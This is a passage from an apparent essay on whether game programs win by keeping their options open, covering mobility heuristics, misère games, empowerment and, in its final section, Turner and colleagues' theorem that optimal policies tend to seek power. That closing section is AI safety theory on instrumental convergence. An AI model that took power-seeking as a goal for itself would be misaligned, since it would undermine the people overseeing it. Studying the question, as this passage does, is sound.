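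In a race game like Breakthrough, a player with many available moves can still lose by one move. The mobility heuristic added about 5 points there, while rewarding quick wins added about 30. In Santorini, where players race to the third floor of a building, mobility added 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

Hex players fill one cell per turn, so the number of available moves is as uninformative as in tic-tac-toe. On the standard board of 121 cells, the first player has 121, then 119, then 117 moves available, and so on, while the second has 120, 118, 116. If the first player wins on move 61, both have averaged 91 available moves, and the mobility reward is 1. If the second player wins on move 60, the averages are 92 and 91, and the reward is about −0.99. These values nearly match the plain reward, and Cohen-Solal left mobility out of the Hex experiment.

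Rules that force captures can make the number of legal moves change sharply from turn to turn. In checkers, offering a piece can cut the opponent's legal moves from nine to one, the compulsory capture. A heuristic that rewards restricting the opponent scores this highly whether the sacrifice sets up a double capture in return or just loses a piece. MINI-Player's strategy has this weakness because it counts the opponent's moves right after its own. Checkers was still the best of its nine games. However, versions of checkers differ on whether players must capture, so the result may reflect the value of taking pieces more than the effect of the rule.

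Othello doesn't fit neatly into any row. The goal is to have more discs, not more moves, but a player who runs short of safe moves must make a bad one, such as giving up a corner. In *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, Levene and Fenner describe restricting the opponent's choice of moves and widening one's own as a well-known midgame strategy. Disc count is a poor guide at that stage. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* uses flipping the most discs as its example of greedy play and tests whether players can find something better.

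It is therefore surprising that the mobility reward did much worse than the plain reward in Othello, at 18.5% against 49.8%. One possible reason is that it can lead a program to choose play that wins less often. A certain win always earns more than a certain loss, but most positions are uncertain, and a program learns something like the average reward that follows similar positions. Suppose one line of play gives the first player 12 moves to the opponent's 8 on average, with a 40% chance of winning. Its average reward is 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.67, or about 0.2. Another line gives 8 moves to 12 but a 60% chance of winning, and its average reward is about −0.2. The program would choose the first line, although it wins less often. Mobility can thus help a program reach its goal but do harm when it is made part of the goal.

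### An extra option is not the same as a position with more options

If everything else in a two-player game stays the same, giving a player one more legal move cannot lower that player's minimax value, because a position is worth as much as the player's best move there. If the player has moves worth 30 and 50, the position is worth 50. Adding a move worth 70 raises the value to 70, and adding one worth 20 leaves it at 50 because the player can ignore that move.

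According to the hand-tying principle, an extra move does not hurt a player, because they can ignore it. Milley and Renault (2016), in *Restricted developments in partizan misère game theory*, point out an exception for games in which a player who cannot move wins. A player with no moves wins such a game immediately on their turn, so giving them a first legal move takes away that immediate win. If they already have at least one move, adding more does no harm.

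Chess has the same exception. A player who is not in check and has no legal move draws by stalemate, but would lose if they had a single legal move and it led to their being checkmated. Forced captures cause a different problem. A new capture makes the player's other moves illegal, so the rest of the player's options do not stay the same, as the principle requires. The principle also assumes that one player's gain is the other's loss. Where interests partly overlap, an extra option can hurt by changing what others expect. For example, a general who can retreat may find it harder to convince the enemy that he will fight.

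The hand-tying principle doesn't imply that a player should choose the position with more moves, because it compares a position with the same position plus a move. A mobility heuristic compares positions that may differ in every other way. For example, a position with one move worth 100 is better than a position with ten moves worth 0 each.

The trouble is greatest when a player would rather pass. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, one step from becoming a queen. Black has only a king, which blocks the pawn on e8. If it is Black's turn, the only legal move is king to f7. White then plays the king to d7, promotes the pawn and wins. If it is White's turn, passing would win, but the rules don't allow it, and all six of White's legal moves draw. Five abandon the pawn, and the sixth, king to e6, leaves Black in stalemate.

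Chess players call it zugzwang when having to move is a disadvantage. Bleicher and Haworth, in *6-man Chess and Zugzwangs*, searched tables of perfect play for such positions in endings with up to six pieces, and describe them as uncommon. So having to move does little harm in most chess positions, which is one reason simply counting moves works tolerably well there.

The Red and Blue game shows how being forced to use extra moves can hurt a player. If Red were allowed to discard its remaining moves after making any move, Red would win under both goals, whoever starts. When the player who cannot move loses, Red would keep all its moves and win as before. When the player who cannot move wins, Red would make one move and discard the other two. Blue would still have to move, and Red would then have no moves left and win.

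Larsson, Milley and colleagues (2018), in *Progress on misère dead ends*, call a stock of moves like this a "perfect murder". They studied games in which a player who runs out of moves never gets any more, and a player who cannot move wins. They proved that a larger perfect murder is never worse for its owner than a smaller one, provided the smaller one contains at least one move. Having one move rather than none still matters, because the owner has to use at least one.

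A column of four blank cells in Domineering works the same way. The vertical player has three legal placements and can choose between making one move and making two, because a domino at either end leaves room for another, while a domino in the middle uses up the whole column. Three separate columns of two also give three legal placements, so a mobility heuristic gives them the same score, but they commit the player to three moves if the game lasts that long.

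### What happens when the goal is reversed

In the original Red and Blue game, reversing the goal reverses the winner. Milley and Renault warn that this is not generally true. Who wins a game when the last player to move wins does not, by itself, determine who wins the misère version, in which the last player to move loses. The right strategy for the misère version is generally neither the same as the strategy for the normal game nor its opposite.

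Under the same goal, a spare move can be a burden in one position and an advantage in another. Consider a game in which Red goes first and the player who cannot move wins. If the only move available is a private one for Red, Red must play it, and Blue, now stuck, wins. Without that move, Red would win immediately. The result changes if there is also one shared move that either player can take. Without the private move, Red must take the shared one and Blue wins. With the private move, Red plays it first, Blue has to take the shared one, and Red wins.

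Larsson and colleagues describe a larger case, a region of the board where whoever plays first gains many moves that only they can make. Both players want to open this region if the player who cannot move loses, but neither does if that player wins. Under the second goal, each tries to make the last move everywhere else so that the other has to open it. Players therefore want spare moves for most of such a game, as they would under the ordinary goal. Larsson and colleagues remark that moves are generally good in these games "except at the very end", so a program that minimised its moves from the start would be making a mistake.

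Few experiments compare real games with their misère versions. Cazenave tested four such pairs in *Playout Policy Adaptation for Games*, but for a different purpose. His program gives every move a weight, initially zero, and chooses moves in playouts with probability proportional to e raised to that weight. After each playout, it raises the weights of the winner's moves and lowers those of the alternatives. The program played 500 games at each setting against UCT with random playouts. The table gives the results on 8 × 8 boards with 10,000 playouts per move.

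| Game | Ordinary goal | Misère goal |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 54.4% | 97.8% |
| Domineering | 58.0% | 83.4% |
| Knightthrough, which is Breakthrough with knights | 64.6% | 100.0% |
| Nogo, which is Go without captures | 46.4% | 89.4% |

The same method, with the same moves available, worked far better under the misère goal in every pair. Cazenave suggests that misère games are waiting games, in which avoiding moves that lose at once is important, and that his program learned to avoid them in its playouts. The results show that reversing a goal can greatly change how well a method works, but they don't show how it would affect mobility, because the program doesn't count moves.

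Misère Breakthrough, in which the first player to reach the far row loses, should be a waiting game. Pawns only move forward, so each side has a limited supply of safe steps, at most 88 on the 8 × 8 board, and the player who uses them up first has to step onto the losing row. Spare moves should therefore be worth more than in ordinary Breakthrough, where they hardly matter. In misère Domineering, spare moves should be a burden, at least near the end, because the player who runs out of moves wins.

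The value of mobility is harder to predict in giveaway checkers, where players try to lose all their pieces. A player near victory has few moves, but getting there requires forcing the opponent to capture, which takes some choice of moves. Restricting the opponent could help in both ordinary and giveaway checkers, for opposite reasons.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of mobility in both a game and its misère version. MINI-Player's results for Connect4 and Connect4 Suicide come closest, but the number of moves barely varies in either game. Stephenson and colleagues found 13 games in which inverse mobility was the sole best heuristic, but their paper doesn't name these games or separate the misère ones.

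### Do extra moves cause wins in chess?

Players who are ahead often have more moves, but that doesn't prove that the extra moves put them ahead. Chess programmers argued about this decades before general game playing competitions began.

The psychiatrist Eliot Slater collected the first substantial figures on mobility in chess. In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), he counted legal moves in master games from seven tournaments and matches. In 78 games that ended in a win by move 40, both players' counts rose as they brought out their pieces and fell as they exchanged them, while the winners' lead in legal moves kept growing.

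He then took 380 games in which material was level at move 20. Let M be White's lead in legal moves on a scale from −1 to 1, presumably the difference divided by the total. Let f be White's wins minus Black's wins, divided by the number of games. The figures lay close to the line

f = 0.086 + 1.658 × M

With equal mobility, White still had a slight advantage, probably because White moves first. If White had 35 moves and Black 28, M would be 7/63, or 0.111, and f would be 0.27, the same value Slater found for White being a pawn ahead at move 20.

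Mobility was less impressive at predicting single games. Slater scored predictions by their errors, and random guessing would give 89 error points per hundred games. That figure fits a rule that counts two points for confusing a win with a loss and one for confusing either with a draw. Ranking the games by mobility at move 20 reduced the total to 63, and adding material reduced it to 55. Slater called this efficiency "rather low", though no method could predict every result, since masters often throw away won positions later. He estimated from Alekhine's notes on his games that such mistakes alone would account for about 40 points.

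Slater thought mobility was fundamental. He argued that checkmate reduces the opponent's freedom to nothing, and speculated that the same principle might hold in other contests, "from draughts to war". Stalemate weakens this argument, because it also leaves the opponent with no legal moves but is only a draw.

In *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, by MacDonald, Stumpers and Alan Turing, Turing accepted that mobility was a useful measure of who stood better in normal play, but denied that a player should therefore try to maximise it. Someone who studied men's laundry, he suggested, might find that successful men sent more shirts to the wash and conclude that washing more shirts was the way to get ahead. The masters Slater studied weren't trying to have as many legal moves as possible. A program that tried to might find moves that raise the count without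 bringing the advantages that usually come with it.

Slater replied that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of advantage. That makes it less likely that mobility is just a result of winning, but something else could produce both. A stronger player, for instance, might develop pieces sooner and also play the ending better. The physicist F. L. Stumpers added the counterexample of Alekhine's Defence, which strong players used successfully even though Black moves a knight around the board without gaining any mobility.

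Hartmann (1987) used far more positions but left the question open. He compared winners and losers on ten features in 62,965 positions from grandmaster games. According to Levene and Fenner, he found a strong correlation between the number of choices a player had per move and the proportion of games won. Hartmann cautioned that his method could show whether a feature was relevant but not how important it was compared with others. He also analyzed each position separately, so he didn't test whether keeping a lead in mobility over several moves mattered more.

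The 1987 article *Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental*, by another Larsson, accepted that several definitions of mobility correlate highly with good positions and with winning, but denied that mobility is fundamental. Larsson proposed other definitions as more useful and argued that an extended, second-order analysis of mobility was not worth the computation it required.

Extra pieces are the most obvious alternative explanation. A player who is a rook ahead has more moves because of the rook, but might win by capturing with it. Slater's 380 games count against this as a complete explanation, since neither side was ahead in material at move 20. The two explanations may still overlap, because a rook may be valuable partly for the moves it provides. Clune's regression ranked the chess pieces by how many moves they produce, and the result was close to their traditional order.

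Unlike correlations, experiments in which a program deliberately seeks mobility can answer Turing's objection. Levene and Fenner analysed one such kind of program, which, like Beal's, searches ahead but scores positions at random. If one move leaves the opponent a single reply and another leaves three, the program chooses the first about three times out of four. More generally, they proved that the program is at least as likely to choose one move as another if the first never leaves the opponent more choice and never leaves the player less.

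Beal found that deeper search improved play, which is some evidence that seeking mobility causes wins in chess. But the improvement may also come from captures, which reduce the opponent's moves, and from the additional checkmates that a deeper search finds. Levene and Fenner treat the idea that mobile positions are good as an assumption about the game. Their theorem would also hold in a game where such positions were bad, and a deeper search could then make the program worse.

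The Ludii matches are also experiments of this sort, and they show that adopting the rule causes wins on average across that collection, though perhaps mainly by saving pieces. Surakarta, where the goal is to capture every enemy piece, fits that explanation. In Cohen-Solal's experiment, the mobility reward reached 55.6% in Surakarta, compared with 33.5% for the plain reward and 68.9% for a reward for having more pieces.

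Amazons is a cleaner test because it has no captures, according to Piette and colleagues. Both sides keep the same number of pieces, so extra pieces can't explain the 12 points that the mobility reward gained. However, a more detailed reward might have helped regardless of what it measured. A match in Amazons between a mobility player and one with no heuristic, both searching to the same depth, would settle this. Ludii includes Amazons, so the data that Stephenson and colleagues put online should already contain the result.

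## Do broader measures of future options do better than counting moves?

In Amazons, Cohen-Solal's programs did much better with a reward for territory, a broader measure of a player's options, than with one for mobility. Mobility's record in other games might therefore be mixed partly because counting moves is a poor measure of a player's options.

A count of legal moves is a crude measure because several moves may have the same result. In many video games, for example, a player can press any of four arrow keys, but every key that pushes against a wall leaves the player in the same place. The count also leaves out later moves, so a move into a dead end adds as much to it as a move that opens up many possibilities.

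### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure that deals with both problems. The measure, also called empowerment, was partly inspired by mobility in Othello but was meant to apply to animals and robots too. It is the most information that an agent's next n actions can carry about the resulting state.

Imagine that a player uses a sequence of n actions as a coded message, and a friend who sees only the resulting state tries to work out which sequence it was. Empowerment is the largest amount of information the player could send this way:

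E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the sequence of actions, and S is the state after n steps, or as much of it as the player can perceive. H(S) is the uncertainty about that state when the actions are unknown, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the player could use to choose a sequence. The result is in bits, where one bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities and two bits distinguish four.

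In a one-player game without chance, the actions determine the state, so H(S | A) is 0. That leaves H(S), which reaches its maximum of log₂ K when all K reachable states are equally likely. As Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, a program can therefore calculate empowerment here by counting the different states it can reach in exactly n steps and taking the logarithm. For example, a player who can step in four directions on an open grid has 16 two-step sequences, but they end in only nine cells, so two-step empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

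Mobility and empowerment can rank positions differently. Suppose position X has four legal moves, but they lead to only two different states, and in each of those the only legal move changes nothing. Position Y has two legal moves, each leading to a state with two more, and those four second moves all lead to different states.

| | Position X | Position Y |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves now | 4 | 2 |
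| States reachable in one step | 2 (1 bit) | 2 (1 bit) |
| States reachable in two steps | 2 (1 bit) | 4 (2 bits) |

Mobility favours X, one-step empowerment rates them equally, and two-step empowerment favours Y.

Empowerment also falls when moves have unreliable results. If two moves lead to different states, one-step empowerment is 1 bit. If each move has a 10% chance of producing the other move's result, empowerment drops to about 0.53 bits, although the player still has two legal moves.

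In chess, however, two different legal moves never produce the same position. One-step empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the move count, so it ranks positions exactly as mobility does. In most board games, empowerment can improve on mobility only by looking further ahead, which makes it closely related to the n-step mobility in the Stanford course.

### Boxes and ghosts

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2014), in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, tried empowerment in two simplified video games. They added a second stage to the calculation. The program plans n steps, then estimates how much control it will still have over the next m steps, and favours plans that keep that control high.

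One game was based on Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a small maze but can't pull them. Anthony and colleagues removed the usual target squares for the boxes and gave the program no goal. In the harder level, three boxes sat in separate traps, and a careless push could leave a box stuck for good. The program looked 14 steps ahead, with five more in the second stage, and chose four plans from about 268 million sequences. Only 13 of those sequences fully freed a box.

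In 100 runs, at least one of the four plans recovered the first box as far as possible in 81 runs, the second in 43 and the third in 69. In 35 runs, the four plans included such a plan for every box. Four random sequences would almost never free even one box, so chance can't explain these results.

But the experiment didn't measure winning, because the game had no way to win. The level also suited the method, since a free box gives the player more to control than a stuck one. A normal Sokoban level can have a target in a corner, where a box can never move again, so a player that only tried to keep its options open would have a reason not to finish the level.

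A related problem appeared in a smaller level, where a box blocked a doorway and the player could push it left or right. When the second stage was five steps long, 92.7% of the chosen plans left the box alone and put the player next to it. From there the player could reach 38 states, compared with 31 after pushing the box either way. Such a player could keep putting off the choice, which is a problem if anything depends on making it.

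The other game was a version of Pac-Man without pills or points. Three ghosts chased the player through a maze, and the score was the number of steps the player survived. This score is closer to a measure of winning, though surviving isn't enough to win the original game. Anthony and colleagues ran 100 games from each of three starting positions for every combination of n from 1 to 4 and m from 0 to 4.

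With m at 0 (ordinary empowerment), the ghosts caught the player easily, and planning further ahead didn't help. The program counted the different states it could reach at the end of its plan, and states in which it was dead or trapped counted as much as any others. Adding even one step of the second stage improved survival, and each further step improved it more. In this game, a broader measure of options helped only when it also took account of what the player could do from the states it reached.

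The successful player also had an odd habit of letting a ghost get right behind it. A ghost directly behind the player moves predictably, which gives the player more control over what happens next. That control includes the ability to get itself killed at any time, which doesn't help it survive.

Anthony and colleagues also compared their empowerment program with a mobility program that searched equally far ahead. The player stood on a wall between two rooms and could drop into either but not climb back. In half the runs, they rotated the controls in the eastern room, so that pressing north moved the player south, for example. The empowerment program chose the western room in all 1,000 runs. The mobility program chose the eastern room in about a quarter of its runs, because rotating the controls doesn't change the number of moves. Empowerment has an advantage where actions have uncertain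 effects, but this advantage doesn't apply to games like chess and Othello, whose rules fix the result of every move.

### Winning also ends the player's options

When a player dies, its actions no longer affect anything, so its empowerment is zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, observed that this makes an agent avoid death without any penalty for dying. In a world of blocks and lava, their agent built a bridge to a new area without being given a goal. The world had no winning condition, so they studied the agent's behaviour.

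A win usually ends the game too, leaving the winner with zero empowerment, so a program that only maximised empowerment would avoid winning as much as losing. A program that plays to win has to check the result of finished games separately, as the Ludii programs did, and use its measure of options only for unfinished positions.

The same difficulty appears in *Beyond Playing to Win* (Guerrero-Romero, Louis and Perez-Liebana, 2017), a study of 20 arcade-style games from the General Video Game AI competition. In that competition, programs can simulate the effects of their actions but don't receive the rules. Five search programs played each game 20 times for each of four aims.

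| Aim | How the program scored a win | What the study recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Win | As the best result | Games won: 10% to 59%, depending on the program |
| Explore the level | As badly as a loss | Share of the level visited: 28% to 77% |
| Discover objects and what they do | Half as badly as a loss | Objects and interactions found |
| Predict the effect of each interaction | Half as badly as a loss | Size of the prediction errors |

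Guerrero-Romero and colleagues reported win rates only for the programs that were trying to win, so we can't tell from the study whether exploring or learning about a game helps a player win it. The other three aims discouraged winning, because there is nothing more to explore once a game ends. The study does show that a search method's strength depends on its aim, since an evolutionary method came last at winning and exploring but second at both knowledge tasks.

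Exploration also differs from empowerment. Exploration means visiting new positions, whereas empowerment measures how many positions a player could reach from its current one, whether or not it ever goes to them. MINI-Player's exploration strategy was the best of six in three of its nine games, but this is therefore only indirect evidence for keeping options open.

*Game State Evaluation Heuristics in General Video Game Playing* (Santos and Bernardino, 2018) did measure wins, using the same 20 games. The programs ranked wins above all other game states and losses below them. For states in between, they started with the game's score and subtracted penalties, such as for returning to places already visited. They also rewarded good health, collected resources and being near objects that had proved useful. Programs with the new evaluations won more games than their original versions.

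That is better evidence that broad measures can help, although some of these terms have little to do with options. It also fits the Othello result, in which including mobility in a program's reward did harm. In Santos and Bernardino's programs, exploration couldn't outweigh winning, and it mainly helped to choose between positions the score didn't separate.

### What does an opponent do to a player's options?

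In a two-player game, the position after a player's next few moves also depends on the opponent. To calculate empowerment, a program therefore has to assume how the opponent will play, and that assumption can change the result completely.

Suppose a player has two moves, x and y. After x, the opponent can move to position p or q. After y, the opponent can move to q or r.

| Assumed opponent | What happens | The player's empowerment |
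|---|---|---|
| Answers x with p and y with r | The result always shows which move the player made | 1 bit |
| Picks replies at random | Half the time the result is q, which could follow either move | 0.5 bits |
| Always produces q | The player's choice makes no difference | 0 bits |

The player has two legal moves in every case. A strong opponent might not choose q, since leaving the player without influence isn't necessarily the best way to win.

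Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, used the random assumption for a computer-controlled enemy in a dungeon game. They built on a method that Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) had developed for friendly companions. The enemy chooses the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × its own empowerment − 0.5 × the player's empowerment + 0.1 × its influence on what the player perceives

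The first two terms are the empowerment version of relative mobility. The third gives the enemy a reason to stay close enough to affect the player. All three are calculated with a three-step lookahead.

On a platform surrounded by lava, the enemy pushed the player into the lava and blocked the way back. When the researchers gave the enemy the power to heal, it still pushed the player in, but then healed them just enough to keep them alive. An enemy trying to win would have let the player die, but this one kept something it could control, because the player was alive but too weak to get back to the platform.

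The study described behaviour in a few scenarios and didn't measure how often either side won. The researchers also had to change the enemy's model of the game so that injured characters' actions failed more often. Without this change, a three-step calculation would often miss the danger of losing health, which doesn't limit a character's moves until the character dies. The change is sensible, but a general player would have to discover for itself that health matters.

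The random model also made the enemy underestimate the player, because it treated the player as equally likely to walk into lava or away from it. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius suggested assuming that the player maximises empowerment too. That should work better in games where progress brings more options, but it would predict the wrong moves in giveaway checkers.

Salge and colleagues accept that a winning condition can conflict with empowerment, but suggest that such conditions may be contrived and that progress in most games increases a player's options. The Ludii results give some support to the second point, since maximising mobility did better than minimising it on average. But people do play misère games and giveaway checkers. Like a move count, empowerment ignores the payoffs. With the same assumed opponent, it therefore ranks unfinished positions the same way in a game and its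 misère version, and measuring options more accurately would not change that.

### The cost of looking further ahead

Empowerment takes far more computation than mobility, because a program has to follow sequences of moves, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. In Salge and colleagues' block world, an agent has 12 possible actions at each step. An exact four-step calculation took 22,621 simulated actions, and there are almost 62 billion ten-step sequences.

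An opponent makes this worse. If each side in a chess game has 30 legal moves, looking ahead three of one's own moves and the two replies between them means following 30⁵, or about 24 million, sequences. A program in the video game competition has 40 milliseconds per action. Computing empowerment also leaves less time to search for a win, which was already a problem for MINI-Player's much simpler mobility strategy.

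Keeping only one sequence for each reachable state saves time. Anthony and colleagues did this in the first stage of their calculation, so its running time grew with the number of states instead of the number of sequences. This helps a lot in a small maze, where many routes lead to the same place, but less in chess, where the number of positions also grows quickly. Their second stage still took exponential time.

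Salge and colleagues instead adapted UCT to explore the actions that kept leading to new states. In one test, the agent stood on a small platform connected by a narrow bridge to a much larger area. With at most 10,000 simulated actions, the best version moved towards the bridge in 52% of 100 runs, compared with 2% for random sampling. The test measured how well the program found states with high empowerment, but not whether those states helped it win.

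Recent work uses neural networks to estimate empowerment in worlds too large for an exact calculation. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) train one network to learn skills, which are ways of behaving that lead to recognisably different futures. The better the network can distinguish the results of skills that start from a given state, the higher that state's estimated empowerment. A second network then learns to reach states with high estimates. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agents learned to make and use tools, and to build houses at night when enemies appeared.

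These behaviours would help a player survive, and nobody rewarded them directly. But the researchers had to decide which differences between states to count. In Crafter, they counted only changes to the agent's inventory. If they had included health and hunger, an agent could have gained empowerment by learning to make itself ill as well as healthy.

Without such a restriction, an agent may waste time on options that don't matter. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps playing with a switch because it has many settings. It proposes making every action use up energy so that the agent can't do this forever. A chess player who shuffles a rook around behind the pawns can also reach many different positions, and chess has no energy limit to discourage this.

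Empowerment can also help an agent that does have a goal. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) estimate empowerment from recordings of earlier behaviour. Guiding agents with this estimate improved their exploration in tasks that reward them only for reaching a goal. But the benefit may not be specific to empowerment. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) found that a bonus for empowerment helped about as much as a bonus for curiosity in four small grid worlds with rare rewards.

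Each of these experiments covers only a few environments. Ji and colleagues used Crafter and two simulated robot settings, while *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used empowerment to analyse choices in one game, Little Alchemy 2, where players combine elements to make new ones. Having more combinations to try is close to the goal of that game. A fair comparison with mobility would use both measures in the same search program, give them equal time, and count wins across a collection like Ludii's, including the games where fewer moves are better.

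## Can board games test instrumental convergence?

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence doesn't specify how to count goals or situations. One way is to count them across a collection of games. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) takes another approach, proving a theorem that under certain conditions most goals favour actions that keep more options open. Board games break several of those conditions, so the Ludii results can't directly confirm or refute the theorem.

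### What the theorem claims

The theorem concerns a single agent that moves between a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and fixed rules, which may involve chance, determine where it goes next. A goal assigns a reward to every state. The agent is optimal, meaning it always chooses the actions that give the highest total reward, with each reward multiplied by a fraction γ for every step of delay.

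Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over possible goals, of V(s) − R(s)

V(s) is the total reward from the best course of action starting in s. R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. Suppose every reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. A state from which the agent can move to any of three others and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards.

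Power in this sense differs from empowerment, which depends on how many results an agent can bring about within a chosen number of steps. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, two states have the same empowerment however many steps the agent looks ahead. One state still has more power, because only that state lets the agent pick up an early reward without giving up a later one.

The smallest useful example of the theorem has four endings. The action Stop leads to ending a, while Branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose between b, c and d. Only the endings have any value, and reaching one later doesn't reduce its value. Their values are independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties. Each ending is equally likely to be the best, so Branch is the better action three times in four.

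Swapping values gives the same answer, and the general proof works this way too. Stop is better for any goal that makes a the best ending. Swapping the values of a and b makes b the best ending, so Branch becomes better. Each goal for which Stop is better therefore has a partner for which Branch is better. Branch is also better for the goals that make c or d the best ending. With the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 possible goals, and Stop is better for 6 of them and Branch for 18.

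In general, the options after one action must include a copy of the options after the other, differing only in the names of the states. Then, for any goal, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the action with the larger set of options as favour the other. "Most goals" means only this, so the majority may be large or small. The agent must also have no other route to the states beyond the two actions. This condition often fails in chess, where pieces can move back and different orders of moves can reach the same position.

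Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are hard to satisfy, and prove another version for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such an agent tends not to stay in a given state forever if it could stay in at least two others instead. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but replacing the score with arbitrary goals. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it and the game stays frozen. Most goals favour going right, including many unrelated to eating pills, because the player can then still settle into thousands of patterns of movement.

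An action that leads to more power isn't always better, even for a single optimal agent. In another of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. From the more powerful state, the agent can still reach everything it could reach from the other. But going there is the best choice for only a third of random goals, because for most goals it is a detour. A player in a race game like Breakthrough makes a similar detour if it uses moves to free its pieces.

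### More futures help whoever chooses among them

In the four-ending example, Branch is attractive because the agent chooses at the junction. If a hostile opponent chooses instead, Branch leads to the worst of b, c and d. Stop is then better unless a is the worst of all four endings, so it is better three times in four.

| Who chooses between b, c and d | Better action for random goals | Average value of Branch, if values range evenly from 0 to 1 |
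|---|---|---|
| The agent | Branch, three times in four | 0.75 |
| Chance | Neither | 0.50 |
| A hostile opponent | Stop, three times in four | 0.25 |

Stop has an average value of 0.50 in every row. Gallow proves the result for chance more generally in *Instrumental Divergence*. If an agent's desires are random and equally likely to lie above or below the average, then in a single decision the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two actions, however many outcomes each might have.

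In most board games the player and the opponent alternate choices, so the total number of possible endings can be a poor guide to a move's value. Suppose one move gives the opponent two replies, each of which lets the player choose between three endings. Another gives the opponent three replies, each followed by the player's choice between two endings. Both moves keep six endings possible, but if the endings' values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first move is worth 0.64 on average and the second 0.46. This effect underlies Levene and Fenner's theorem about random scores, and it favours relative mobility over a count of one's own moves.

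Instrumental convergence in a two-player game would mean that, for most goals, it helps a player to have more choices and to leave the opponent fewer. The mobility heuristic in the 695-game experiment counted the player's own moves but not the opponent's.

### How the game evidence departs from the theorem

The table compares the theorem's assumptions with the matches that Stephenson and colleagues ran in Ludii.

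| The theorem | The Ludii matches | Effect on apparent support for convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Rules stay fixed while the goal varies | Rules and goals vary together | Could inflate or hide it |
| No outcome has an advantage in advance | People invented goals that make good games | Probably inflates it, but could hide it |
| One agent acts alone | Opponents resist, though many were weak | Resistance hides it, weakness inflates it |
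| The agent finds the best course | Search stops after two moves | Could hide or inflate it |
| Power covers everything the agent can still achieve | The heuristic counts legal moves | Hides it where counts are uninformative, inflates it where they follow material |

When games differ in both their rules and their goals, it is hard to tell which made mobility useful. Mobility might do well in games won by capturing pieces because captures preserve the player's choices, or because that goal happens to reward having pieces. A collection with many capture games would then give mobility a good average, even if it gave no advantage under most other goals for the same boards and pieces.

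Inventors chose the goals of their games deliberately, so board games aren't a random sample of possible goals. Most games require players to achieve something, such as capturing pieces, connecting them or reaching the far side, and these goals may reward an active position more often than arbitrary goals would. A random sample would include giveaway checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, as often as ordinary checkers. But inventors may also have rejected the games that most favour mobility, since a game that anyone could win by counting moves would soon become dull.

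Real games also give many endings the same payoff, so twenty losing moves are worth no more than one. In the four-ending example, if b, c and d always have the same value, Branch is better only half the time. The theorem's three-in-four advantage requires that their values can differ.

The effect of shallow search is more complicated, because the theorem and the matches start from opposite ends. Turner and colleagues start with an agent that finds the best course and ask whether that course keeps options open. The Ludii experiment starts with a program that prefers to have more moves and asks whether it wins. The four-ending example shows how these questions can have different answers, depending on how well the agent chooses later:

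- An agent that always finds the best of the four endings gets 0.80 on average.
- An agent that always picks Branch and then finds the best of three gets 0.75.
- An agent that always picks Branch and then chooses at random gets 0.50, the same as it would get from Stop.

Keeping options open helps only if the agent can later recognise a good one. A program that searches two moves ahead can do this near the end of a game, but in the middle it may collect options it can't use. Its results would then hide a benefit that a stronger player would get. Shallow search could also inflate the value of mobility if extra pieces and moves mainly help a player survive blunders.

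Turner and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem with a lottery example. Some sequence of actions would let you buy the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They describe a learner that can go to a place with two endings or to a place with three, but will almost certainly never find two of the three. With rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal agent has a power of 3/4 at the place with three endings and 2/3 at the other. The learner effectively has one ending at the place with three, so its power there is 1/2, and the place with two endings is better for it.

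*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli) extends the result to agents that aren't optimal. Roughly, it requires that changing the agent's goal can redirect it to one outcome as readily as to another. An agent that samples two of the four endings at random and goes to the better one meets this condition, and it still ends up at b, c or d three times in four.

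A fixed-depth search can fail this condition. Suppose a program's search reaches ending a but not b, c or d, and the program gives every unfinished position a middling score. It will pick Branch only when a is worse than middling, which is half the time. If the search reached b, swapping the values of a and b would change what the program does, but the search stops before b. So the extended theorem doesn't automatically cover the Ludii programs, even though it covers many imperfect agents.

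Positions with equal move counts can also differ in power in the theorem's sense. Suppose black has one mark on a tic-tac-toe board and white has two in a line, and white always completes a line when it can. Black has six legal moves, which a mobility player rates equally. Five of them let white win at once, so each leads to a single final board. If black blocks the line instead, it can choose between four cells after white's reply. If those choices lead to different final boards, and black's goal gives each final board a random value, blocking is better than any given one of the other moves for at least four goals in five.

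### Does the number of favourable goals predict what an agent will do?

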